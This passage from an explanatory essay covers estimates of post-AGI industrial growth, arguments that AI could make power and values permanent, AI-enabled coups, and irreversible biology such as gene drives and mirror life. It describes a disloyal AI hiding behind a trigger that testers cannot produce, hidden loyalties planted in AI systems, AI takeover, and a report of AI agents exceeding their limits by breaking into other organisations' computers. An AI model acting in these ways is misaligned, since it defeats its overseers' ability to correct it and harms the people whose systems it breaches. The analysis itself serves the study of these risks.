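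Their second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. They suppose that a robot costs $100,000 and, because it never stops and works more efficiently, does the work of six manual labourers who each earn $40,000 a year. It would earn back its price in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because mass production would need new factories, then shorten it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They rightly give this method less weight, because it values robots' work at today's wages, which would fall once hundreds of millions of robots competed for the same work.

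### An estimate from 398 industries

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and a longer series on the subject. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A lorry factory, for example, needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity, and the power company needs transformers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) adds data on the equipment that each of 398 industries uses and how quickly it wears out. Binder then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find which mix of industries could grow fastest, and how fast.

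Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but technology otherwise stays the same. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free, and equipment runs as much as it does now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computer chips cost money | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
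| Mining gets more expensive, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

If equipment ran every hour of the week, the last two doubling times would fall to about 9 and 15 months. The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would take about a year to double because most of its capital would be buildings, power plants and heavy machinery. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy would double in just over two years with equipment running its current hours.

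He finds similar rates for other industrial countries, so the result isn't specific to the American accounts. His estimate also roughly matches Davidson and Hadshar's, though it doesn't rely on large gains from better management. Both estimates assume full automation, and neither is evidence that it will happen. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

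### Starting from today's economy

The existing economy has too many shops and offices, and too few machine-tool factories, to start growing at these rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) models the transition to an economy that could, while requiring that nobody's consumption falls below its present level. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs it and it is the slowest important sector to expand. If half of output goes to investment and new equipment takes half a year to start operating, energy production in the model doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

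In a simpler version of the model, investors put only 0.1% of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector would grow as large as the rest of the economy in about 12 years. Most people would not have to take part, or even approve, for the economy to double, but the investors would still need land, minerals and permission to build.

Growth might speed up before there were many robots. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could direct human workers through phones and cameras, which would bring average workers and firms closer to the level of the best. With more people moving into manual work, they estimate a total gain of about tenfold. That seems too high for the economy as a whole. Ten times the output would need close to ten times the steel and electricity, which would require new mines and power stations even if workers were better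 directed.

Robot production is starting from a low level. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but few of the robots could do useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which are much more useful at present, but their output was doubling only every eight years.

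Denain and Rivière then imagine that, at the end of 2027, robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them soars. A new factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume people run the expansion, so it could go faster if AIs managed it and robots did the building.

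Wartime production shows that output of complicated machines can more than double every year. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. However, the aircraft industry took workers, metal and factories from the rest of the economy. A whole economy cannot grow this way because it has to build the new capacity itself.

Advanced chips may be a harder limit than robots. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine the materials for chip factories, then build and run them, and the extra chips train better AI. In the discussion below Part 1, a reader argued that the most advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck, because the industry that makes them is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy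 would need, and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He acknowledged that his data might hide the problem, since the accounts include chip-making in a larger sector.

The speed of growth depends heavily on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In Binder's central estimate, one $275,000 server does the work of more than a hundred people, but the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. He accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth a great deal, though he doubts that this would last long.

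### Could growth get faster still?

All of these estimates hold most technology fixed. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually shrink to days or weeks, citing examples from biology. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, more than six doublings. Rats are stronger and cleverer than flies, and their populations can double in about six weeks.

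Flies and rats show that complicated machines with brains can reproduce quickly. But laboratory flies are given their food, while an industrial system would have to build the mines, refineries and power plants that supply it, and the time this takes counts towards its doubling time. Algae are a fairer comparison because they collect their own energy. The fastest double every few hours in good conditions, but they can't generate electricity or make steel. No organism makes anything like the range of products that industry does.

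Engineering calculations give a better idea of what might be possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (Binder, 2026) considers *energy payback time*, the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. No economy can keep growing faster than its energy supply can reproduce itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce that much energy, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a much lighter system, with panels that last only one year, storage for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Its payback time is about 10 days, and its doubling time is 16 days once he includes the factories that make it and the delays in building them.

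This partly supports a doubling time of weeks. But the design covers only energy, and it relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder finds it plausible that robots, vehicles and chips, which have long supply chains, would be slower to reproduce.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that production gets cheaper with experience. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. They assume that the number of humanoid robots grows a billionfold, from fewer than 100,000 to the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. That is about 30 doublings, which would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours. With their most favourable learning rate, it would fall below a second, so the trend must stop at some point.

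Industry has far less experience making humanoid robots than building mines, offices and power plants. If energy use is the guide, industry can grow only about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before it uses 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. At the average learning rate, nine doublings would shorten a one-year doubling time to between six and seven weeks. At the slowest learning rate that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely, the doubling time would still be more than three months when industry reached that limit.

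### Seven doublings

People use energy at a rate equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Reaching 1% would require a hundredfold increase, or slightly less than seven doublings. That would take about 156 years at 3% annual growth, but less than seven years if energy use doubled every year.

The second figure assumes that annual doubling starts immediately. In Binder's model of the transition, the first two doublings take 6.6 years. If each later doubling took between 1.2 and 2 years, the economy would reach 1% after 12 to 16 years. Either way, an increase that would take until well into the next century at ordinary growth rates could happen within a small part of this one.

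Land would be one of the first problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of oceans or deserts would be enough for a hundredfold increase in energy use, but solar panels capture only a fraction of the sunlight that hits them. By Binder's figures, panels covering all the land on Earth would produce about 300 times as much energy as people use now. A hundredfold increase would therefore require about a third of the land, or a large area of floating panels. Building that would displace a great many people and much of what lives there.

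Nuclear power would need far less land but would add heat. A hundred times today's energy use, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 3.7 watts per square metre, close to the heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists expect such a doubling to eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. Solar power on the ground would add less heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand. The extra heating would stop if people shut the power stations down, but some of the damage might remain.

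Materials would limit some ways of building before others. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at present costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A tenfold larger economy would need over 5 billion tonnes of copper in total, and geologists estimate that only 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain, including undiscovered deposits. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and both aluminium and iron are extremely abundant.

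Past shortages support Binder's view that substitution usually works, since few if any important minerals have ever run out. But engineers and miners had decades to respond to those shortages. In an economy that doubled every year, they would have to redesign products and open new mines within months. Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mineral prices would not slow growth much, but a shortage that took years to fix might.

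### Who would want it, and who would allow it?

A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day. Machine owners can use their machines to make more machines even without consumer demand, but they need a reason to do so. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standards would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary wants could therefore justify three or four doublings, about half the number needed to reach 1% of sunlight. Further growth would probably depend on new products, huge demand for computing, or competition for power.

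Military competition could give governments a reason to keep expanding production with no obvious upper limit. If two economies doubled every year and one had a two-year head start, the leader would produce four times as much as the other. Each government might keep expanding mainly because it feared the other would. Growth driven by military competition is also the kind most likely to produce weapons on a scale that makes irreversible harm possible.

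Regulation could slow all of this, most easily in electricity and construction, where growth is already slow and projects need permits. Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion. He argues that a state that banned automated factories would lose the business to its neighbours, and that even if the United States and China both held back, other countries would be tempted, so "someone would say yes". That may be too confident, because an automated economy large enough to matter would need mines, ports and power stations that are visible to satellites. Governments could therefore check an agreement to limit it more easily than a ban on secret software research. They would still have to reach that agreement and keep it, though each could get very rich by breaking it.

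### The dispute among economists

Many economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder objects that they usually conclude this because they deny that AI will be able to do everything people do. One widely cited analysis estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade, but he says it in effect assumed that AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities.

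Economists who accept the premise get much higher growth rates. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed models with outcomes ranging from a modest rise in growth to growth that speeds up without limit, depending largely on how far machines can replace labour in making goods and finding new ideas. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the claim that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks could hold it back.

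Charles Jones's weak links challenge Binder's assumption that no essential task needs people. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining task. The figure of 20 is cautious in one way, because it assumes that doing more of the automated tasks can never make up for doing less of the human one. But it also assumes that a former accountant or lorry driver could do the remaining task as well as the people who do it now. If that task took ten years of training, growth could stall much sooner.

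Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) could be fairly modest even if the number of factories doubled every year, because spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce. For this reason, Binder does not forecast GDP. Physical output is more useful for judging whether irreversible change is possible, because a drone does the same damage whatever its price.

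In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive economic growth. He tested, among other things, whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether capital owners' share of income was rising. Most of the results were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, and such tests can miss a change that begins only when machines can replace nearly all labour. They would be more informative now. If robots and AI were starting to make production independent of workers, investment in machinery should rise sharply as a share of output, probably several years before the economy doubled in size.

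## Could power and values be fixed permanently?

An industrial explosion could give one government far more power than its rivals, but no regime has yet been powerful enough to make itself permanent. Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", lasted 12 years. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and pulled down many of the monuments.

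In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman review the main reasons past regimes ended and argue that AGI could remove each one. If they are right, political power and the values of those who hold it could become irreversible in a way they have never been before.

### Why past regimes ended

Foreign invasions brought down many regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government that ruled the whole world would face neither threat. World government has been technologically possible for only a short time, so the fact that none has existed yet is weak evidence that none ever will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only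 that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

Leaders also die, and their successors often have different ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most dictators lose power in some other way first. A leader's death therefore matters most in regimes that have already dealt with their other threats, such as one that AGI protected from coups and invasions. AI systems don't age, and medicine might one day stop people from ageing too.

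New technology changes what people value and who holds power. Agriculture brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This kind of change would end at *technological maturity*, the point at which people or AI systems have invented every major technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think new technology could stop having these effects much sooner, because a coalition that was already dominant could adopt any useful invention itself. They acknowledge an exception for a regime committed both to staying in power and to letting its citizens think and communicate freely. If a new technology led the citizens to want a different government, the regime would have to give up one of these commitments.

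Finally, people inside the country may revolt. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can launch a coup or stand aside while someone else does. If loyal AI systems did all of these jobs, people could not bring down the regime by refusing to serve it. Rebels would have to defeat the regime's forces, which could be far stronger than their own.

To remove all four causes, a regime would need to preserve its goals exactly, have AI systems enforce them loyally and competently, and prevent anyone else from disrupting this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find the arguments that a regime could preserve its goals and prevent disruption solid, but they are less certain about loyal enforcement.

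### Storing a goal for millions of years

Writing preserves only part of what its writers thought. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of genetic engineering, because they didn't record enough of their views. With AGI, founders could store a mind that understood their intentions in detail. They might spend years explaining to an AI system how to apply a constitution in difficult cases, then keep a copy for later generations to consult. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

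The stored mind would be a digital file, so an institution could protect it by keeping copies in different places. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any given year, and replaces any lost copies from the survivors at the end of each year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Over a trillion years, the chance of losing the file would be only about one in 100 million.

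The yearly replacement is essential. If nobody replaced lost copies, the last of the ten would disappear after about 290 years on average.

The result also depends on the losses being independent, which is less plausible for larger events. *The Precipice* puts the risk of a natural catastrophe that would end human civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. If such a catastrophe would also destroy every copy, the yearly chance of total loss would be at least one in a million. That is 100 trillion times the calculated figure, and adding an eleventh copy in the same kind of place would make almost no difference to it.

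Machines could survive many disasters that people could not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust would block sunlight for years. Computers could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy. A deliberate attack is harder to rule out. If all ten sites use the same software, a hacker who finds one flaw could erase every copy in an afternoon. Among the threats to a world-dominating institution, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity.

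Copying also cannot correct a mistake in the original. Suppose the founders want an AI system to protect their citizens' wellbeing, but it has learned to maximise the wellbeing that citizens report. Ten perfect copies would preserve this mistake for as long as they would have preserved the right goal. Regular restoration could make the mistake harder to fix, because the institution might treat a correction to one copy as damage and overwrite it.

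Running a mind creates more chances for error than storing it, but an institution can perform each step on several machines and use the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a trillion trillion would roughly double the hardware needed per step. Ordinary hardware faults are therefore unlikely to end such an institution.

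### Could AI enforcers stay loyal?

An AI system is *aligned* with a goal if it competently pursues that goal and departs from it only by accident. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say people currently know less about controlling AI than about controlling each other. But they expect AI to become more reliable than people, given enough time and effort. Designers could build systems without competing desires for status or survival, test copies in thousands of simulated crises, and examine the computations that lead to each decision.

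Tests alone would not be enough to show that an AI system is loyal, because a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that the testers could not produce. For example, it might wait for the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but too hard for the testers to calculate. Only tools for reading the system's internal computations could find such a plan in advance, and nobody knows how well these tools would work on AI systems as capable as people.

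The founders of a lasting institution would have some advantages over today's AI companies in aligning AI. They wouldn't need superhuman AI, and they might accept a system that mostly shared their values, because the alternative is trusting many generations of human successors. Once dominant, they could also ban competing AI systems and then use very slow and expensive alignment methods. But they wouldn't have this last advantage while still competing for dominance, and a group that took shortcuts to win could lock in the goals of a badly aligned system.

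A critic could therefore object that the argument assumes a solution to AI alignment, which nobody has solved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept the assumption, but they think that if people kept building more capable and numerous AI systems without solving alignment, those systems would probably end up ruling the world. The one alternative they allow for is that people agree not to build such systems.

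Even a well-aligned AI system might change as it learns. Error correction protects a program from accidental damage, but not from changes caused by learning, and AI officials would have to learn about new people, technologies and problems. Human values seem to be mixed in with everything else a person knows, so learning can change them, and the same may be true of AI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could regularly reset its AI officials to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgement. The copy would first have to learn about the current situation, and a biased briefing could mislead it, so they propose briefing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the answer.

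Majority voting could remove random errors. If nine systems each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that at least five are wrong is about one in 1,100. But this again depends on independence, and the nine systems would be near-identical copies. An argument that changed one system's judgment might change the judgment of all nine.

A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any argument that might affect their values. At the extreme, it could end all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. If progress stopped before anyone could leave the planet, however, the civilisation might go extinct in the very long run.

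Careful moral reflection might instead lead almost everyone to similar conclusions, whatever they believed at first. If so, an institution could preserve any set of values it chose only by preventing such reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

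### Keeping everyone else from interfering

Suppose one institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. To keep that power, it would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it does not control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could do this without controlling most of what people say or believe, and could even let them change its policies by voting.

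In the most intrusive form of surveillance, a separate AI system would watch each person all the time. In 2022, eight leading AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and could do roughly as much computation as a human brain, or more. Running them all year for one person would have cost about $88,000, more than six times the world's average output per head. The price would have to fall about 600-fold for this surveillance to cost only 1% of today's output. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this would take 11 to 36 years. It would take less time if the economy grew quickly, or if most people needed watching only occasionally.

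Watching other AI systems would be harder. A supervisor might not understand what a much more capable system was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. That could force the institution to choose between progress and security.

Natural events would pose little danger for a very long time, apart from the sun's expansion in a few billion years. Alien civilisations could be as powerful as the institution, but models suggest that humanity's descendants won't meet any for billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that, aliens aside, a society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, and they would give this a probability of at least 20%. The lower figure of 20% is more appropriate for so long a period, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few centuries.

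### Other ways to hold on to power

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adopts this argument about AI-run institutions and adds several other ways values could last. One is that rulers could live indefinitely. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A weakness of this method is that the copies might be unusually likely to plot against each other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person can come into conflict.

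Even rulers who die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. This could preserve a society's values even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, parents could unintentionally end it by making their children share their moral views.

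*Self-modification* might stop people from changing their minds, which living longer would not do. People may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it permanent. Some edits would also leave people with no reason to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire. These edits would matter most if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

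If power were concentrated globally, whoever held it would face no pressure from competitors. A world dictatorship would not by itself fix the future permanently, because the dictator could still give up power or reflect carefully on how to use it. But MacAskill thinks careful reflection would be less likely, since nobody could force a dictator to answer opposing arguments. He adds that people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A committee or elected world government might be much less cruel, but it would also have no outside rivals pushing it to change.

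Power could also become fixed while remaining divided, if holding territory were much easier than conquering it. This is called *defence-dominance*. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways around them. If defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no one would invent a new weapon to overcome it, and whoever held territory at that point could keep it. MacAskill thinks settling other star systems could lead to defence-dominance. This would fix the borders between powers but not the values inside them, so each power would still have to solve the problems of succession and drift.

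### How short-term power could become permanent

A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very likely stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can make a regime permanent.

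A regime whose terms keep getting longer can last indefinitely only if its risk of falling in each term also keeps shrinking. Suppose the first term is ten years and each term is twice as long as the last, but the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every one. Its chance of surviving 17 terms, or about 1.3 million years, would be only 17%, and its chance of surviving longer would keep falling towards zero. If the risk instead halved with each term, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, the regime would have an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. Most of the risk would come in the first few terms, so opponents would have to act early to stop it.

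MacAskill speculates that the founders of the United States may already have started such a process. Liberal values have lasted there for more than 250 years, in a modified but recognisable form. If the country won the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future. But they would owe much of this influence to events that no one could have predicted in 1787.

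### A small group could seize power

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate or at least stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this safeguard in three ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with personally loyal AI systems. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a loyalty that stays hidden as governments and armies come to rely on them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons far better than anyone else could.

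An AI-enabled coup would be more dangerous than an ordinary one because AI would also help the new ruler stay in power. Military juntas often fall because the officers who took power start to disagree. A ruler whose AI soldiers obeyed only him would not depend on other officers. But a successful coup would not guarantee lasting rule, and if several countries had comparable AI, they might stop him.

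Each of the three dangers has a corresponding safeguard. AI systems in the army and government could be built to obey the law rather than any individual, outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies could have access to the most capable systems. All three would be easier to put in place before a coup than after one.

### Losing control to AI systems

AI systems could also take power for themselves if they had goals their developers did not intend and people could no longer correct them or shut them down. This risk overlaps with the risk of a person using AI to seize power. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take over, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control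 those systems.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not discuss how stable the world would be after an AI takeover. Many of their arguments would still apply, since AI rulers could copy themselves, use error correction and do without human supporters. These rulers might have trouble keeping their own successors loyal, but this would not necessarily help people. Humanity could remain powerless permanently even if the goals of the ruling AI systems kept changing.

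MacAskill notes that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Anyone who says this would be bad for the long-term future, and not just for the people alive at the time, must therefore judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. Most people would probably make that judgement, but it concerns how good a future civilisation would be, not only whether one exists.

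In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had gone beyond the limits set for them, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. These incidents are evidence that developers don't fully control their systems. They provide hardly any evidence about whether power or values could be fixed permanently, because the developers could still intervene and the agents gained no lasting power over anyone.

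### Would the effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of present events fade over long enough periods, as later events cancel or overwhelm them. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, examines a careful version of this objection. His models include *exogenous nullifying events*, later events that wipe out the difference an earlier action made. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes his main comparison, which is between two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries is expected to give people an extra 10,000 years of healthy life in total. Spending it on pandemic research is done in the hope of preventing a catastrophe that would change the whole future.

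If nullifying events have the same probability, q, every year, the chance that an effect survives for t years is (1 − q)^t, and on average it lasts about 1/q years. If q is 1%, an effect has a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If q is one in a million, it has a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 37% chance of lasting a million.

Judging by history, q for governments is much closer to 1% than to one in a million. MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide, because the causes of past change could disappear. He gives the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

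*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber criticising MacAskill's 2022 book, calls the book's historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. The roulette example is not evidence for the pattern, since it assumes that society will eventually settle.

History does not refute the pattern either, because no past regime had AI enforcers or rulers who never aged. Causes of change that nobody has thought of are a greater difficulty. For a regime to last a million years on average, the combined chance of collapse from all causes must be no more than about one in a million per year. Observers couldn't confirm a risk that low by watching the regime, because 50 years without a collapse would let them rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 6%. So confidence in million-year stability has to come almost entirely from theory, including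 a theory of how minds that don't yet exist would behave.

The objection is much weaker against loss of control and extinction. A revolution might end a dictatorship, but people who had lost control to AI would have few ways to get it back, and an extinct species would have none. The objection is also weaker against effects that don't depend on one regime surviving. A dictatorship that lasted only 1,000 years could still determine which people, values and AI systems came after it.

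### Would rivals allow it?

The argument that a world government could be permanent starts from the assumption that one group is already dominant. Before that point, other countries would have strong reasons to resist, and some have nuclear weapons. A government that saw a rival approaching permanent dominance might sabotage the rival's data centres, steal its AI systems or threaten war.

MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to favour whoever leads in AI, since AI capabilities might grow so fast that even a small lead would become decisive. How likely this is depends on how sharply AI progress accelerates and how easily others can copy the leader's advances. Resistance would not always prevent lock-in. A single country could fix its own institutions and keep a stable share of world power. Two countries could make a treaty and have all their military and police AI systems enforce it,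 provided each could verify how the other's systems worked. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a shared AI enforcer could make agreement easier, because neither side would have to trust the other to keep its promises.

Another objection came from a reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay. If several immortal institutions had conflicting values, natural selection might decide between them, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. One answer in *AGI and Lock-in* is that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources whatever their ultimate goals, in which case their values would give them little competitive advantage.

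This answer works only if the institutions are equally willing to compete. In an automated economy, growth depends on how much output the owners reinvest. If machines produce their own value in two years and 5% of them wear out each year, an economy that reinvests half its output grows by about 22% a year, while one that reinvests four-fifths grows by about 42%. If the two start at the same size, the second is about 20 times larger after 20 years. Institutions that cared about their citizens' comfort could therefore lose to those that cared only about expansion. This pressure would ease once nobody could find new resources to claim, or if defence became strong enough to protect smaller economies from larger ones. Until then, competition could remove many of the values people had tried to make permanent.

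### Would anyone choose it?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody may want lock-in, even if it is feasible. Most people have revised some of their moral views during their lives and might prefer to remain free to do so. Those who did want permanent institutions would have to agree on what to make permanent, which could be a much larger obstacle than the cost.

Rulers have often tried to eliminate competing values. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Stalin had around a million people killed in the Great Terror between 1936 and 1938 to remove opposition inside the Communist Party and beyond. These cases are good evidence that some people with power would try to entrench it,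 but they do not show how many would also want to limit their own future choices.

People with better motives might also want to make some arrangements permanent. Many groups could agree on a lasting ban on weapons able to destroy civilisation. Liberals who feared a fascist takeover might try to make one impossible, and fascists would have the same reason to entrench themselves against liberals. In a very rich society, such measures might cost little compared with what people had left to spend.

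Leaders could also want stability in order to survive. If AI systems think much faster than people, many political crises could happen in a single year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that human leaders might have to make society far more stable than it is now just to live out their natural lives in safety. Much of the effort would come at the start, in building systems to check AI loyalty and enforce agreements, and extending the arrangement might then be easy. A government could therefore end up ruling permanently without ever deciding to, by repeatedly choosing to protect itself for a little longer.

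## Which changes to living things, the planet and space could not be undone?

Many physical changes need no upkeep, unlike a regime, which has to keep its enforcers loyal and its rivals weak every year to last. A species that has died out stays extinct even if nobody guards the result, and a probe that has left the solar system at nearly the speed of light keeps going. Some of these changes are possible with technology that exists or nearly exists. A speedup matters much more for the others, which would take an economy many times larger than today's.

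### Genes that spread themselves

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that nearly all the offspring inherit. Modern drives cut the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap.

Suppose a gene drive works perfectly, does the insects no harm, and starts in 1% of a population's gene copies. If the insects mate at random, the share of copies without the drive is squared each generation, so it falls from 99% to 98%, 96% and then 92% in the first three generations. After eight generations, 92% of copies carry the drive, and after nine, more than 99% do. An ordinary harmless gene would still be at about 1%. Mosquitoes in a warm climate can produce nine generations in less than a year, though a drive would take longer to cross a continent because the insects have to carry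 it there.

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London wiped out caged mosquito populations within 11 generations using a gene drive that made females sterile. Nobody has announced a release in the wild. Biologists still need drives that keep working when resistant mutations appear, and need to know how a drive behaves outside a cage. AI could help with the design, but a field trial of a drive that spreads without limit would itself release it into the wild, so the main obstacles are testing it safely and getting permission.

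Whether people could reverse the release of a gene drive depends on what the drive does. A drive that destroys a population disappears with its last carriers, and anyone who had kept a colony could bring the species back. A drive that only alters the mosquitoes, for example so they can't carry malaria, would stay in the wild. Biologists could release another drive to overwrite it, but that drive would have to reach every place the original had reached and would leave its own DNA behind, so the change is irreversible in practice. Such a change might also be very good, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children.

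Gene drives are no threat to the human gene pool this century. They work only in species that reproduce sexually, and they spread from parents to offspring. This would be slow in humans, because nine generations would take more than 200 years.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should create one. Some of the 38 scientists had previously had the long-term goal of doing so.

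Scientists worry about mirror bacteria because immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through the skin or gut and the body clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead, in people, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria might also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them.

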